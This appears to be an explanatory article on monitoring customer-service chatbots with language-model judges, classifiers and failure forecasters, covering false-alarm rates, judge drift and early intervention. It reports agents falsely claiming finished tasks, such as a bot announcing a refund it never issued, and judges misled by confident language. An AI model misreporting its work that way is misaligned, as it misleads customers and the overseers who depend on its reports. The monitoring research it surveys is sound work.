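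The team can sample some kinds of conversation more heavily than others, for example by scoring every chat in which the bot looks up a refund and 10% of the rest. It should be careful about filtering by length to save money. LangChain's guide to conversation judges suggests scoring only threads under a certain number of turns, which would leave out the long conversations in which harm can build up.

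Spending limits can also interrupt scoring. Grafana stops its language-model judges when the monthly allowance runs out, while its other checks continue. When a judge reaches its weekly limit, LangSmith pauses it until Monday. A busy week could therefore leave the bot without a judge when the most customers are using it, unless someone gets an alert about the limit.

### A small model trained on several judges

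A team can also replace the judge with something cheaper, such as a trained early-warning monitor, which costs little per turn once someone has paid for its training data. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a small evaluator called MTDEval. Five large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, compared about 11,000 pairs of conversations, and MTDEval learned from their verdicts to give a single conversation a quality score.

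During training, the difference between two scores determines the probability that conversation B is better than A:

P(B is better) = Φ((f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 × σ))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and σ, the uncertainty in each score, is set to 1. If A scores 1 and B scores 2, the probability is 76%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the judges' choices and estimates how reliable each judge is, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

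MTDEval took 0.10 seconds per rating on two consumer graphics cards, while an ordinary language model of the same size took 0.41 seconds. MTDEval is faster because it produces a number without writing any text. At that speed, a rating would fit into the quarter second left in a voice call.

MTDEval's accuracy depends on the task. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties, it agreed with people 81.3% of the time, compared with 79.5% to 81.2% for four large models. On MT-Bench, its ratings of single conversations correlated with people's at 0.59, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the large models. In judging which of two conversations was more accurate, MTDEval matched people 72% of the time and GPT-4o 86%.

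MTDEval would be a poor replacement for the refund judge. Tang and colleagues trained it on everyday conversations, not on checking replies against a policy, and note that it can inherit the biases of the judges it learned from. It also rates whole dialogues, so a team would need to test it on unfinished conversations before using it to score them.

### Measuring progress after each exchange

Some bots mainly collect information, such as an order number, a purchase date and the reason for a return. *Dialogue Telemetry* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2026) proposes two measures for such conversations and tests them on simulated interviews about a missing hiker. The program has a list of categories to fill, such as location and medical needs, and updates both measures after each question and answer.

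The first measure estimates how much useful information is left in a category. Its main part multiplies the uncertainty about the category by the chance that another question will help. That chance is estimated as (useful answers + 1) / (questions asked + 2). If the bot has asked about location four times and learned something once, the chance is 2/6, or 33%. If it has asked about medical needs once and learned something, the chance is 67%. If the bot is equally uncertain about both, medical needs is the better category to ask about next.

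The second measure, the stalling index, rises when the bot repeats a category within three turns and gets a similar answer with little new information. Suppose it asks about location twice, the answers have a similarity of 0.9, and the second adds only 0.02 to a completeness score that runs from 0 to 1. That small gain reduces both parts of the index by 10%, so the repetition part is 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.30 and the similarity part is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. Their average is 0.58, above the alarm threshold of 0.20. If the second answer had added 0.2, the index would have been 0.

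The index flagged both stalls that the researchers planted in one 20-turn interview and no turns in an efficient 20-turn interview. This is weak evidence, because they defined a stall as repeated questions with little gain, which is largely what the index measures. The method also needs a scorer to rate how much each answer adds, and using a language model for this removes much of the saving. The index could show that the refund bot keeps asking for the same order number, but not that it gave the wrong deadline.

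### A classifier for false claims of success

A much simpler program can sometimes outperform a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when the database shows they haven't, such as an airline bot that announces a refund it never issued. The main data set of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations included 616 of these false successes.

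The classifier weighs words and two-word phrases by how distinctive they are, then uses decision trees to score the conversation. Advani compared it with five language-model judges under several prompts. The table shows the best judge setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 given the conversation without the agent's closing message.

| | Classifier | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Time per conversation | 1.19 ms | About 4,000 ms |
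| False successes found when flagging 10% of conversations | 72% | 13% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The classifier would take 12 seconds to score 10,000 conversations one at a time, and the judge would take 11 hours. The judges did badly because they treated confident language as evidence of success. Giving them the full task specification didn't help.

The gap between 72% and 13% makes the classifier look better than it is, because the two figures come from different mixes of conversations. The published results imply that about 7% of the classifier's test conversations were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of a set are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of the set can find only about 22% of them, even if every flag is right. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the mix in this way, and the classifier's is still clearly higher than the judge's.

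At the 10% rate, half of the classifier's flags were mistaken, so Advani recommends it only for choosing which conversations to review. A simpler version averaged 0.69 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, and it needed 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain to reach 0.83. The study used finished conversations and older judges, so it doesn't show how either method would do on a prefix or how much a current judge would narrow the gap.

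For high-stakes cases, Advani recommends checking the agent's claims against the state of the system. If the refund bot says it has issued a refund, a program can look up the order before the customer sees the message. This check uses a database query instead of a judge, but it works only for claims the database can confirm.

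## False alarms when bad replies are rare

Suppose the refund team's bot sends 10,000 replies in a week and 50 of them are bad, a base rate of 0.5%. The judge has a recall of 90%, so it flags 45 of the 50. Its false alarm rate is 2%, so it also flags 199 of the 9,950 good replies. Of the 244 flags, 45 are right, a precision of 18%, so an employee who checks them will find nothing wrong about four times out of five.

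The next table changes the recall or the false alarm rate and keeps the 50 bad replies.

| Recall | False alarm rate | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 244 | 18% |
| 100% | 2% | 249 | 20% |
| 90% | 1% | 145 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.45% | 90 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 55 | 82% |

Perfect recall barely helps, while halving the false alarm rate helps a lot. At a given base rate, the share of flags that are right depends on how many times more likely the judge is to flag a bad reply than a good one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1% this ratio must reach 99 for half the flags to be right. At 0.5% it must reach 199, and the judge in the first row has a ratio of 45.

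*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. If 0.1% of views are of content that breaks a rule, even a 0.1% false alarm rate makes about half of the detections wrong. The Pinterest team therefore tunes its prompts to minimize false alarms while keeping recall acceptable.

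Precision measured on a test set can be badly misleading for the same reason. If half the replies in the test are bad, the judge in the first row has a precision of 98%. Recall and the false alarm rate carry over to real traffic much better, as long as the test replies resemble the real ones.

### Each turn is another chance of a false alarm

Even rare false alarms add up when a judge scores every reply, for example when a conversation's score is its lowest turn score. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of good replies and its errors are independent, a faultless 20-turn conversation has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 2% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per turn.

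Errors within a conversation probably aren't independent, though. A customer who keeps mentioning another shop's 60-day policy might confuse the judge at every turn. The following table uses a beta-binomial model, in which the false alarm rate varies between conversations but still averages 2%. A correlation of 0 means that errors are independent, and 1 means that in a faultless conversation the judge is wrong about every reply or none.

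| Correlation between turns | Faultless 20-turn conversations with a flag | Average false flags in each of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 2% | 20 |

The total number of false flags is the same in every row, but with a higher correlation they fall in fewer conversations. If each flagged conversation leads to one interruption, fewer customers are interrupted needlessly. However, a second flag in the same conversation is then weaker confirmation than it seems, because the judge may be repeating its first mistake.

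A team can avoid estimating the correlation by defining the false alarm rate for whole conversations. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents that work through a task in steps. It takes successful runs, records the most suspicious score in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceeds it. Because each run contributes its most suspicious score, the threshold accounts for length and correlation. By the paper's formula, a team that wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 successful runs, or 149 for a rate of at most 2%.

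This can greatly reduce recall. Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on one question-answering dataset with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%. It caught only 36% of the failed runs when they applied it to the raw scores, but 78% when they first trained a small model to distinguish the score patterns of good and bad runs.

### Estimating the true rate of bad replies

The share of replies that the judge flags isn't the share that are bad. In the refund example, the judge flags 2.44% when only 0.5% are bad. The flagged rate is made up of the bad replies the judge catches and the good replies it wrongly flags:

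flagged rate = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate) = (0.0244 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 0.5%

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. It works here because the example supplies the exact recall and false alarm rate, which a real team has to estimate.

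An error in the recall changes the estimate only slightly. If the team believes the recall is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate moves from 0.50% to 0.56%. But if the team believes the false alarm rate is 1.5% instead of 2%, the estimate roughly doubles to 1.06%, and at 2.5% it falls below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall minus the false alarm rate is small. In this example that difference is large, at 0.88, but the estimate is still unstable because the top of the fraction is so close to zero.

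If people label 500 good replies and the judge flags 10 of them, the false alarm rate is 2%, give or take 1.2 points. With 100 labeled bad replies as well, Lee and colleagues' variance formula puts the true rate of bad replies at 0.5%, give or take about 1.4 points, so the team can't rule out zero or a rate almost four times as high. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the good replies. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten examples of each kind first, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

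For rare failures, having people check the flags is usually safer. If they confirm 45 of the 244, the team knows that at least 45 replies were bad. Dividing by the recall of 90% gives an estimate of 50 bad replies, or 56 if the recall is really 80%. This estimate doesn't use the false alarm rate, but it still depends on the recall, which can be based on a few misses, as in the earlier sample of 200 replies.

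At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For the refund judge, it is 82% of the measured rate. When the measured rate suddenly rises, the Pinterest team also relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting that anything has changed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that mental-health emergencies are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers it reports.

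The formula is useless if the judge flags nothing, because the corrected rate is then zero or negative whatever the true rate is. In *Catching One in Five*, the automatic gate on a coffee-ordering agent passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which people found 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. A team that sees no flags should therefore test whether a planted fault can produce one.

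### Why repeated runs help less than they should

A team might try to reduce false alarms by running the judge three times and flagging a reply only if all three runs fail it. If the runs made independent errors, the false alarm rate would drop from 2% to 0.0008%. Recall would drop too, from 90% to 73%, but almost every flag would be right.

But repeated runs of one model mostly make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated runs on LLMBar, the set of pairs with a superficially appealing wrong answer. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The beta-binomial model predicted the accuracy of such panels to within two percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by about eight.

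With a correlation of 0.7, near the low end of that range, the same model gives a very different result for the refund judge.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2% | 90% | 18% |
| All three runs fail, independent errors | 0.0008% | 73% | Over 99% |
| All three runs fail, correlation of 0.7 | 1.2% | 86% | 27% |

Repeated judging changes the result less when the judge's verdicts are already stable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each and was unanimous on 91% of them. Verdicts were less stable in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. In both studies, the majority verdict is only the model's most common answer, which can be wrong. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that averaging repeated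 scores for student essays made them more consistent but didn't make them as accurate as a second trained human rater on most of the tests.

Using different models as judges doesn't fully prevent shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A rule that requires every judge to agree would have let all 51 errors through.

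### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools and handles millions of messages a month, had more flags than its analysts could use. The study covers 21 judges, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis, praising too much or stopping mid-sentence. The judges score single replies offline, often without seeing the earlier turns, and analysts use the flags to decide what to change in the product. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about live scoring.

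Over six months, MagicSchool's judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second language-model judge did not confirm 94% of these failures, though some of those may have been real failures that it missed. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and analysts had to spend time establishing that the judge, not the replies, had caused the drop.

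The team now runs most judges up to three, four or five times, and the system flags a reply in the main queue only if every run fails it. The system stops once a run passes the reply, so a typical good reply still needs only about one call. It records split verdicts separately. The team also chose a model for each criterion: mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and teaching quality, GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for one cheaper judge.

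The third change was to soften the rubrics. Depending on the judge, the new rubric passes matters of opinion, fails a reply only if the fault dominates it, or has the judge assess the reply as a whole instead of failing it for any item on a checklist. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a reply for three complimentary phrases close together, even if the reply also corrected the student's work. The new one fails a reply only if it has at least five complimentary phrases and the praise crowds out the teaching.

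Rohlfs and colleagues tested the changes on 2,482 replies that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to synthetic prompts, most of them designed to be difficult.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that pointed to a real failure | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |
| Replies with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |

Before the changes, 84% of the replies had at least one flag. If the 21 judges had flagged replies independently at their measured rates, the figure would have been 87%. So extra criteria can multiply false alarms in the same way that extra turns can.

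To check that the judges could still find serious problems, the team also wrote 570 examples of severe failures. Before the changes, individual judges caught between 73% and 100% of their own cases. Afterwards, every judge caught all of its cases.

Rohlfs and colleagues say the new rubrics probably caused most of the drop in flags, although they didn't test the three changes separately. They did try repeated runs with the old rubrics for three of the judges, and three runs cut the flags by about 40%. The refund calculation with a correlation of 0.7 gives a similar drop in false alarms, 42%. Five of the final judges run only once, including the one for reading level, which went from flagging 11.3% of replies to none.

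### How far the MagicSchool result can be trusted

The fall from 4,002 flags to 88 is too large to be an accident, but the 49% precision is less certain. Thirty of the 43 real failures were cut-off or malformed replies, which are relatively easy to recognize. The other 19 judges were right on only 13 of 58 flags, or 22%. The team also audited the first set of flags with fixed rules and human review, but the second with human review alone. If the rules wrongly dismissed some real failures, the original precision was higher than 0.6%.

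The team compared settings and reported the result on the same 2,482 replies, with no separate test set. The new judges may therefore raise more false alarms on new replies. Five other judges, which check whether replies follow instructions, never became usable. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the replies, and the headline figures exclude these judges.

The perfect score on severe failures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each judge was tested on only 12 to 79 cases. A judge that catches 12 out of 12 could still have a true recall as low as about 74% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The team also deliberately chose easy cases, keeping only those that people found unambiguous and that several language models also marked as failures.

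The main concern is that a rubric that passes every judgment call will miss some subtler problems that are real but debatable. Requiring a fault to dominate the reply suits excessive praise, but it would pass the refund bot's third reply, which is helpful except for one wrong number. Nobody labeled all the replies that the new judges passed, so the study can't show how many moderate failures they miss. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this tradeoff for an offline queue but say that requiring every run to fail would be inappropriate for frontline moderation.

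### When the judge model changes

A small change in the judge can look like a change in the bot. Suppose an upgrade raises the refund judge's false alarm rate from 2% to 3% while the bot stays the same. The flagged rate rises from 2.44% to 3.44%. If the team keeps using 2% in the correction formula, its estimate of the true rate rises from 0.5% to 1.6%, and the bot appears to give bad replies about three times as often as before.

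A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the older one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and the average score shifted in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125.

An average can also miss the most serious kind of change, in which the judge gives most items the same score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score research proposals. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. They propose a check of about 200 calls before switching versions. If the new scores bunch together, the team should keep the old judge. If the ranking changes more between versions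 than between runs of one version, the team has to rescore the old items. If the scores have only moved up or down, the team can adjust the scale.

Some updates to the judge arrive unannounced, so a team also needs a way to detect them afterwards. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of human-labeled items and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because the items never change, a worse bot can't affect these scores, and any shift in them means the judge has changed. In Li's tests, this method correctly identified a real model change in all 60 runs.

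The monitoring itself can raise false alarms if the team tests for a change too often. Li simulated the common approach of rerunning a statistical test with a 5% error rate whenever a new score arrives. This approach raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each test was another chance to be wrong. Li's method uses a test that limits the total chance of a false alarm however often the team runs it.

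The fixed set has to be large enough to detect the change that matters. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, took about 100. A pass-or-fail verdict gives less information per item than a numeric score. A collapse like MagicSchool's would be obvious from a few dozen good replies, but if the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 3%, a set of 200 would produce about six flags instead of four, which could easily be chance. To detect that rise reliably, the refund team would need thousands of good replies, or a judge that also reports a finer score.

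## Deciding when to step in before the conversation ends

A judge that has the policy can catch the refund bot's false promise at the third reply, but it can't tell how the conversation will end. A conversation can also go badly when each reply is polite and reasonable on its own. For example, a bot may ask for the order number, then the receipt, then the order number again while the customer gets ready to leave.

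A team can base an alert on a judgment that a reply is bad or on a forecast that the conversation will fail. Anyone with the right facts can judge a reply at once, and a flag on a bad reply also shows what to fix, whereas a forecast gives only the chance of trouble and can't be checked until the conversation ends.

### Learning from conversations that have ended

To train a forecaster, a team collects finished conversations and records whether each one succeeded. It then labels every prefix of a conversation with that conversation's final outcome. The refund conversation produces six training examples, all labeled "failed", including the first, in which the customer has only asked a question.

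That label lets the model learn probabilities, though it may seem unfair to apply it to the first prefix. If 1,000 past conversations opened with a question about a late return and 200 of them failed, a well-trained model should estimate a 20% chance of failure after the first turn. The estimate then rises or falls as later turns make the conversations differ.

Long conversations contribute more examples than short ones. Suppose 100 failed conversations have 20 turns each and 900 successful ones have 5. Only 10% of the conversations failed, but 2,000 of the 6,500 prefixes, or 31%, are labeled "failed". A model trained on them without adjustment could overestimate the risk of failure.

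A system can raise an alert when the estimated chance of failure passes a threshold, such as 70%, or it can use a stopping rule that also accounts for the option of waiting for another turn.

### Five signals of a conversation going wrong

In *TRACER*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) trained a conversation forecaster on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues in which one person asks for things such as hotels, restaurants and trains, and another plays the assistant. A dialogue that involved a hotel, restaurant or train counted as a failure if it ended without a confirmed booking. The published results imply that about a fifth of the test dialogues failed.

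TRACER works from a running record of what the user wants. Each detail in the record, such as a hotel's price range, is called a slot. After every turn, TRACER calculates five signals.

| Signal | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Slots whose value has changed at least twice | A user wants a cheap hotel, then an expensive one, then a cheap one: 1 |
| Coverage | Share of the required slots that have a value | Area and type are known but price isn't: 2/3 |
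| Conflict | Times a slot changed after a message that didn't resemble its old value | The area was north, and the user asks for the south side: 1 |
| Fill velocity | New slots filled per turn over the last two turns | Two slots at turn 3 and four at turn 5: 1.0 |
| Domain shifts | Different services discussed so far | A hotel, a restaurant and a train: 3 |

A small neural network processes the sequence of signals. A second network, based on the language model RoBERTa, processes the record, written out turn by turn as text such as "restaurant food is Italian". TRACER combines the two into one failure score between 0 and 1. Using both worked better than using either alone.

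The bot's replies affect these inputs only indirectly, for example when the user accepts a hotel the bot suggested. TRACER would therefore probably miss the refund failure, because the record would contain a stable and complete item, purchase date and return request, but not the false deadline. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found similar misses in dialogues that ran smoothly until the last turns and then failed. They also found false alarms in dialogues that recovered from real confusion.

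### How well TRACER ranks and how early it alerts

ROC-AUC (AUC) is the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. TRACER's AUC was 0.67 with a quarter of each dialogue visible, 0.72 with half, 0.81 with three quarters and 0.82 with the whole dialogue. These figures measure only ranking and don't depend on a threshold.

To measure how early an alert comes, Nourbakhsh and colleagues use an early detection score:

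(T − t) / T

T is the number of turns in a failed dialogue, and t is the turn of the first alert, apparently counting from 0. A failed ten-turn dialogue scores 0.7 if its first alert comes at t = 3 and 0.2 if it comes at t = 8. A failed dialogue with no alert scores 0. The overall score is the average over all failed dialogues.

The average excludes successful dialogues, so false alarms don't lower the score. A system that raises an alert at the first turn of every conversation gets a perfect 1.0. In practice, Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model given three examples in its prompt, scored 0.99 for early detection even though its AUC was 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

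The next table shows the results for different thresholds. The first four rows come from the dialogues the researchers used to choose a threshold, and the last comes from the test dialogues.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Good dialogues disturbed | Early detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.54 | 80% | 47% | 0.60 |
| 0.78 | 49% | 15% | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 24% | 4% | 0.12 |
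| 0.78, on the test dialogues | 54% | 14% | 0.30 |

The researchers picked 0.78 because it gave the earliest alerts while alerting on at most 15% of good dialogues, then kept it fixed for the test. If 200 of 1,000 dialogues failed, TRACER would alert on 108 of them and on about 113 of the 800 good ones, so roughly half its alerts would be wrong. That matches the paper's sample of 100 alerts, 51 of which were on dialogues that ended well. On a service where failures are much rarer, most alerts would be wrong.

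The paper's main results table reports a much better early detection score of 0.73, with the first alert at turn 1.36 on average. Those figures can't come from the frozen threshold, which has a score of 0.30 and an average first alert at turn 3.70. Judging by the other thresholds, a system that first alerted around turn 1.36 would disturb about half of the good dialogues, or more.

TRACER also did best with records that people had checked. When a language model produced the records, as it would have to in a live system, AUC over all prefixes fell from 0.74 to 0.62. On other collections, without retraining, TRACER scored 0.77 for one set of customer-service dialogues and 0.49 for a set covering many other services, so the refund team would need to train such a forecaster on its own conversations.

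### Finding the few messages that matter

Most messages in a failed conversation may have little to do with the failure. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave three language-model judges 100 failures from each of five collections: customer support, appointment booking, attempts to persuade someone to give to charity, and two sets of tasks by software agents. The judges read each failure in full and rated every message from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the outcome.

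The judges gave only 5% to 11% of messages an average relevance score of 4 or more, and the first of these came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the conversation. In the customer support collection, 5% of messages scored that high, and the first came 73% of the way through on average. A customer support chat of median length, 53 messages, would therefore have two or three highly relevant messages, the first at around message 39. A person who rated 50 of the failures without seeing the judges' scores found a similar pattern.

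The judges knew how each conversation had ended, so these ratings don't show when a live monitor could have suspected trouble. A judge who knew how the refund conversation ended might give a 5 to the refusal in the sixth reply, where the failure becomes obvious, and a lower rating to the false promise that caused the failure.

The monitor that Baidya and colleagues built is trained only on each conversation's final outcome, so nobody has to label individual messages. It uses a technique called multiple instance learning to learn how much each message contributes. One network gives each message a risk from 0 to 1, and another gives it a weight, with the weights in a conversation adding up to 1. The predicted chance of failure is the sum of each message's risk times its weight. Training adjusts both networks until these predictions match the real outcomes, which shifts weight toward messages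 that distinguish failures from successes.

Scoring only the six replies of the refund conversation, a trained model might produce this:

| Reply | Risk | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.240 |

The contributions add up to 0.73. But the weights depend on the whole conversation, so a live monitor can't calculate them at the third reply. Baidya and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate each weight from the prefix. The monitor keeps the ten largest contributions so far and combines them with a forecast from an ordinary model trained by labeling every prefix with the final outcome.

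### One setting for accuracy against earliness

A separate part of the monitor, called α-STOP, decides after each message whether to alert or wait. The team controls it with a setting α between 0 and 1. A wrong decision, either a false alarm or a missed failure, adds a penalty of α. Waiting through a full-length conversation adds a penalty of 1 − α, spread evenly over its messages.

With α at 0.9, waiting for another tenth of the conversation adds a penalty of 0.01, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a wrong decision by at least 0.01 / 0.9, or 1.1 percentage points. With α at 0.5, the same wait adds a penalty of 0.05 and must lower the chance of error by at least 10 percentage points. A lower α therefore leads to earlier and less accurate alerts. The team can change the setting at any time without retraining, whereas most of the trained methods in the comparison needed a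 new model for each setting.

A low α can bring back the always-alert problem, because the penalty for waiting also applies to good conversations in which the monitor correctly stays silent. If half of all conversations fail and α is 0.5, alerting on everything at the first message carries an average penalty of about 0.25 per conversation, while staying silent through a full-length good conversation carries a penalty of 0.5. At an α of 0.9, the penalties are 0.45 and 0.1, which favors waiting. A team should check the false alarm rate at its chosen α rather than assume that a middle value is a moderate choice.

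The next table compares the monitor's highest accuracy at any setting, however late the alerts came, with that of a large language model that estimated the chance of failure after every message. For each collection, the researchers used whichever of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did best in validation.

| Collection | Always guessing the more common outcome | α-STOP | Large language model |
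|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 50.2% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Appointment booking | 66.7% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| Charity persuasion | 53.6% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| Agents using apps | 59.8% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| Agents doing simulated housework | 67.4% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

α-STOP did better on all five tests on a measure that combines accuracy and earliness over the whole range of settings. The lead was small for customer support (0.73 against 0.71) and larger for appointment booking (0.58 against 0.51). The persuasion test had only 102 conversations, so that result is less certain. Newer language models may have closed some of these gaps.

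The differences in speed and cost are much larger. For customer support, the small monitor took 34 milliseconds and cost $0.0000075 per decision, while GPT-5.2 took 3.6 seconds and cost about 2 cents. Checking all 53 messages of a median-length chat would cost about $1.10 with GPT-5.2 and $0.0004 with the small monitor. These figures leave out the cost of collecting training data. The customer support monitor needed more than 19,000 conversations with known outcomes, though the persuasion monitor needed only 813.

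### How early a failure becomes visible

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report a useful signal after a quarter of the dialogue, but an AUC of 0.67 is weak. At the frozen threshold, TRACER had caught only 14% of failures by then and 26% by the halfway point. Its AUC rose most between the halfway and three-quarter points, which fits Baidya and colleagues' report that judges found the first highly relevant message well past the middle.

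Their own forecasts show the same split between early hints and late evidence. On customer support, with a simple alert threshold, the ordinary prefix forecast was 70% accurate. The learned contributions alone were 89% accurate, but they rose so late that their balance of accuracy and earliness was worse. Combining the two was 81% accurate and gave the best balance.

The early hints may also reflect how difficult the request is, such as a trip that needs a hotel, a restaurant and a train. TRACER's test dialogues seem to have averaged seven or eight turns, so a quarter of one is about two turns, often too soon for the assistant to have done much wrong. A high score at that point is a reason to take extra care, but it doesn't show that the assistant has made a mistake. For the refund bot, "customer asks about a return after 45 days" could be a warning sign before the bot replies.

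A team may catch some failures in the first half of a conversation, but most of the reliable alerts will probably come later. If the team needs a warning by the third turn, checking replies against the policy is more promising than forecasting failures.

### What to do when an alert comes

The right threshold depends on what happens next. Suppose a failed conversation costs the shop $10. A clarifying question costs 10 cents in customer patience and rescues 10% of the conversations that would otherwise fail. Handing over to a person costs $4 and rescues 60%. If the chance of failure is p, the expected gains are:

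question: p × 0.1 × $10 − $0.10

handover: p × 0.6 × $10 − $4

Asking a question is worthwhile once p passes 10%, and handing over to a person is worthwhile once p passes 67%. But the handover is better than the question only above 78%, so the team should ask a question when p is between 10% and 78% and call a person when it is higher.

These thresholds require real probabilities, and a forecaster's scores may not be real probabilities. TRACER's frozen threshold also happens to be 0.78, but only 55% of the test prefixes that scored above it came from dialogues that failed. Its training gives extra weight to failures because they are less common, which tends to push scores up. Before applying the formulas, a team has to check how often conversations with a given score fail.

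**A clarifying question** is the easiest way to step in. When TRACER raises an alert, it can fill in a question template that fits the strongest signal, such as one that asks for missing details or confirms a choice that keeps changing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared these templates with questions from a small trained model. The templates mentioned 38% of the missing or unstable details on average, compared with 1% for the model, whose questions were fluent but mostly irrelevant. This offline test scored only the wording of the questions. No user answered them, so it's unknown whether they would have kept any dialogues from failing.

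**Rewriting a reply** before the user sees it can remove a mistake, but like any check before display, it makes the user wait. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested this with simulated users who had mental-health vulnerabilities. They found the first reply that a judge scored 7 or more out of 10 for concerning behavior, then continued the conversation twice from there, once with the original reply and once with a safer version. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning after the safer version, and the difference lasted for all five turns the researchers followed. The difference averaged only 0.41 points, so one rewrite helped but wasn't enough to fix a bad conversation.

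In *EduWild* (2026), college students were randomly assigned either to ordinary teaching chatbots or to versions that sent every reply through a correction step. The step reduced the average number of different target failures per conversation from 1.41 to 0.49, out of six possible. The step's instructions addressed those same failures, and the result doesn't show whether students learned more. Because the step ran on every reply, the experiment also can't show whether an alert would have picked the right moments to step in.

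**A human takeover** can help the most, but its success may depend on its timing. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a live system at the shopping company Alibaba in August 2024. In one chat, a customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The bot answered that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

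Two programs monitored the bot's chats, one for requests it couldn't handle and one for signs of frustration. Workers could also take over without an alert. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from the start. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and "came back" means the customer contacted the company about the same problem within seven days.

| Reason for the takeover | Chats | Typical duration | Came back | Rating |
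|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: request beyond the bot | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alert: customer frustration | 954 | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker's own decision | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3 points fewer, but uncertain | 0.52 lower |
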